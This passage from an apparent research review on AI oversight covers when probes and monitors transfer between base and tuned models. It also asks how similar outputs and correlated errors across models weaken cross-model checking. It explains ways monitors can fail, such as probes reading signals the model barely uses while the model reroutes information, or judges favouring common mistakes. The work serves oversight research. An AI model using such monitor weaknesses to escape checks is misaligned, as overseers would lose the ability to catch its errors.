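| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base to tuned | Correctness, ARC | 44% | 80% |
| Base to tuned | Correctness, TruthfulQA | 85% | 99% |
| Base to tuned | Sentiment | 90% | 101% |
| Tuned to base | Correctness, ARC | 34% | 92% |
| Tuned to base | Correctness, TruthfulQA | 98% | 101% |
| Tuned to base | Sentiment | 107% | 97% |

Transfer between a base model and its tuned version is therefore good, provided that the map covers the right kind of text. These averages come from at most four pairs of models and one random seed, and the study didn't test refusal in base models. More importantly for monitoring, the study transferred each tool through a newly fitted map. The high scores are therefore evidence that the two models' representations correspond, but not that a probe trained on the base model would keep working if a developer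 left it unchanged after tuning.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out why coverage matters. Let $\delta$ be the tool's direction in the first model, $X$ the centered activations used to fit the map, and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on large weights. The coverage score is the share of the direction's length that survives the fit:

$$c=\frac{\left\|\delta\,(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X\right\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

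If the two models correspond linearly on this text, coverage limits how far the carried tool can point away from the native one. With an angle of $\theta$ between the two, the bound is

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

The factor $\kappa$ depends on the pair of models and is never below 1. For TruthfulQA, the average score was 0.64 with ordinary questions and 0.93 with task prompts. Even in the best case, $\kappa=1$, the bound allows an error of up to 50 degrees for the map from ordinary questions and 22 degrees for the map from task prompts.

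Someone who updates a monitor after tuning therefore needs text from the situations the monitor should detect. Such text is easy to get for film reviews. It is hard to get for rare or concealed behavior, although this is an inference because the experiments used only common tasks.

A monitor can also rely on a signal that the model hardly uses. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then applied the probes to other models. On those models, the probes were right 66% of the time, slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the information the probes relied on changed 1.5–5.5% of the models' answers. A probe of this kind could keep predicting that a model will answer correctly while the model produces its answer from information elsewhere in the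 network, like the "rerouted" information in the small networks of *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*.

### Models that give the same answers

An overseer can ask one model to check another's work, but this helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Several studies suggest that current models are more alike than one might expect given how many there are.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared many models' answers to open-ended prompts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated prompts rarely come near that level. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, which the paper described as forming two clusters, one of time as a river and the other of time as a weaver.

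Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even when they express different ideas. Using responses from 43 of the original models, they measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. The median was already 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how they separated ideas.

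The effect was smaller but still present. Pairs in the original study passed the 0.8 threshold about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The description of two clusters held up less well, but the models' responses still did not look varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors, 90% of the responses compared time to a river and 3% to weaving. They also point out that the original study had no human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

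*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares answers without embeddings, counting them as the same only if they are the same word. Parikh prompted 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and to pick any word at all, usually eight times per prompt. In 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of all responses. Oak accounted for 95% of the trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the responses to the prompt for any word. When a model didn't give the most common answer, it usually gave the same second choice as the others, as with condiments, where mustard made up 91% of the answers other than ketchup.

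People's answers are less uniform than models' answers. In 20 categories with earlier survey data, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of model responses and 36% of people's first responses. The survey covered American undergraduates around 2004, so a broader population would probably give even more varied answers.

The census also separates training stages. Parikh scored each answer $a$ by its surprisal, which is high if other models rarely give it:

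$$s(a)=-\log_2\frac{\text{count}(a)+1}{N+V}$$

$N$ is the number of answers from the other models and $V$ is the number of distinct answers. With 800 answers and 20 distinct ones, a word that half the answers use scores about 1 bit, and a word that no other model gave scores 9.7 bits. The table shows the average for open models at each stage.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
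| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

DPO accounts for 7% and 15% of the combined drop across SFT and DPO in the two Olmo models, and in Tulu it made answers slightly less similar to those of other models. The base figures are too high, because base models often fail to answer in one word. But a second measurement, which needs no sampled answers, also suggests that much of the agreement predates tuning. The base models already gave the overall favorite the highest probability among the few most popular answers in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In the 32-billion-parameter model, SFT didn't raise that share, but it concentrated more probability on the favorite.

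### Shared errors and shared mechanisms

How much agreement weakens a check depends on the errors. If two models are each wrong with probability $p$, and their errors have correlation $\phi$, both are wrong with probability

$$p^2+\phi\,p(1-p)$$

If two models each fail on 10% of questions ($p=0.1$) and their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of questions, and the second model gets 90% of the first one's mistakes right. If their errors have a correlation of $\phi=0.5$, both fail on 5.5%, and the second model gets 45% of those mistakes right. Using the second model to check the first works worst when both give the same wrong answer, because when their wrong answers differ, the disagreement is at least visible.

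The studies of similar outputs didn't measure this correlation. Oak and hammer are correct answers, and similarity in metaphors needn't extend to bugs in code or flaws in an argument. Some overlap is reasonable to expect, since models learn from similar text and often from one another's outputs. Parikh also notes that *Artificial Hivemind* reports that judge models and reward models score the most common outputs higher, so a judge might favor a common mistake. Still, the link between similar answers and weaker oversight is an inference. Measuring it would require recording how often one model accepts another's wrong answers and comparing that rate with the rate expected if their errors were independent.

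Comparing representations cannot replace that measurement. Usama and Chang compared 14 models on 800 problems using CKA, which measures how far two models treat the same texts as alike. Similarity was higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), which might suggest a common source of error. But the pattern reversed in mathematics, where pairs of models that gave different answers had more similar representations than pairs that agreed (0.951 against 0.906). Networks with random weights also scored higher against one another (0.864) than trained networks did (0.612). A high CKA can therefore come from the architecture and the input, without any shared reasoning.

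The similarity was also concentrated in earlier layers. It averaged 0.875 before the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 after. The models seem to encode a problem similarly and then process it differently.

Similar answers don't show that two models use the same mechanisms. Sharpening the final logits can make two models agree far more often without changing either model's mechanisms. Two models can also have the same representations and give the same answers but use different features to decide. Suppose two models grade proofs, and both represent whether a proof is valid and whether it is written in a formal style. One accepts valid proofs and the other accepts formal ones. If every valid proof they grade is formal and every invalid one is informal, they always agree, which hides the second grader's mistake until someone submits, for example,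 a formal but invalid proof.
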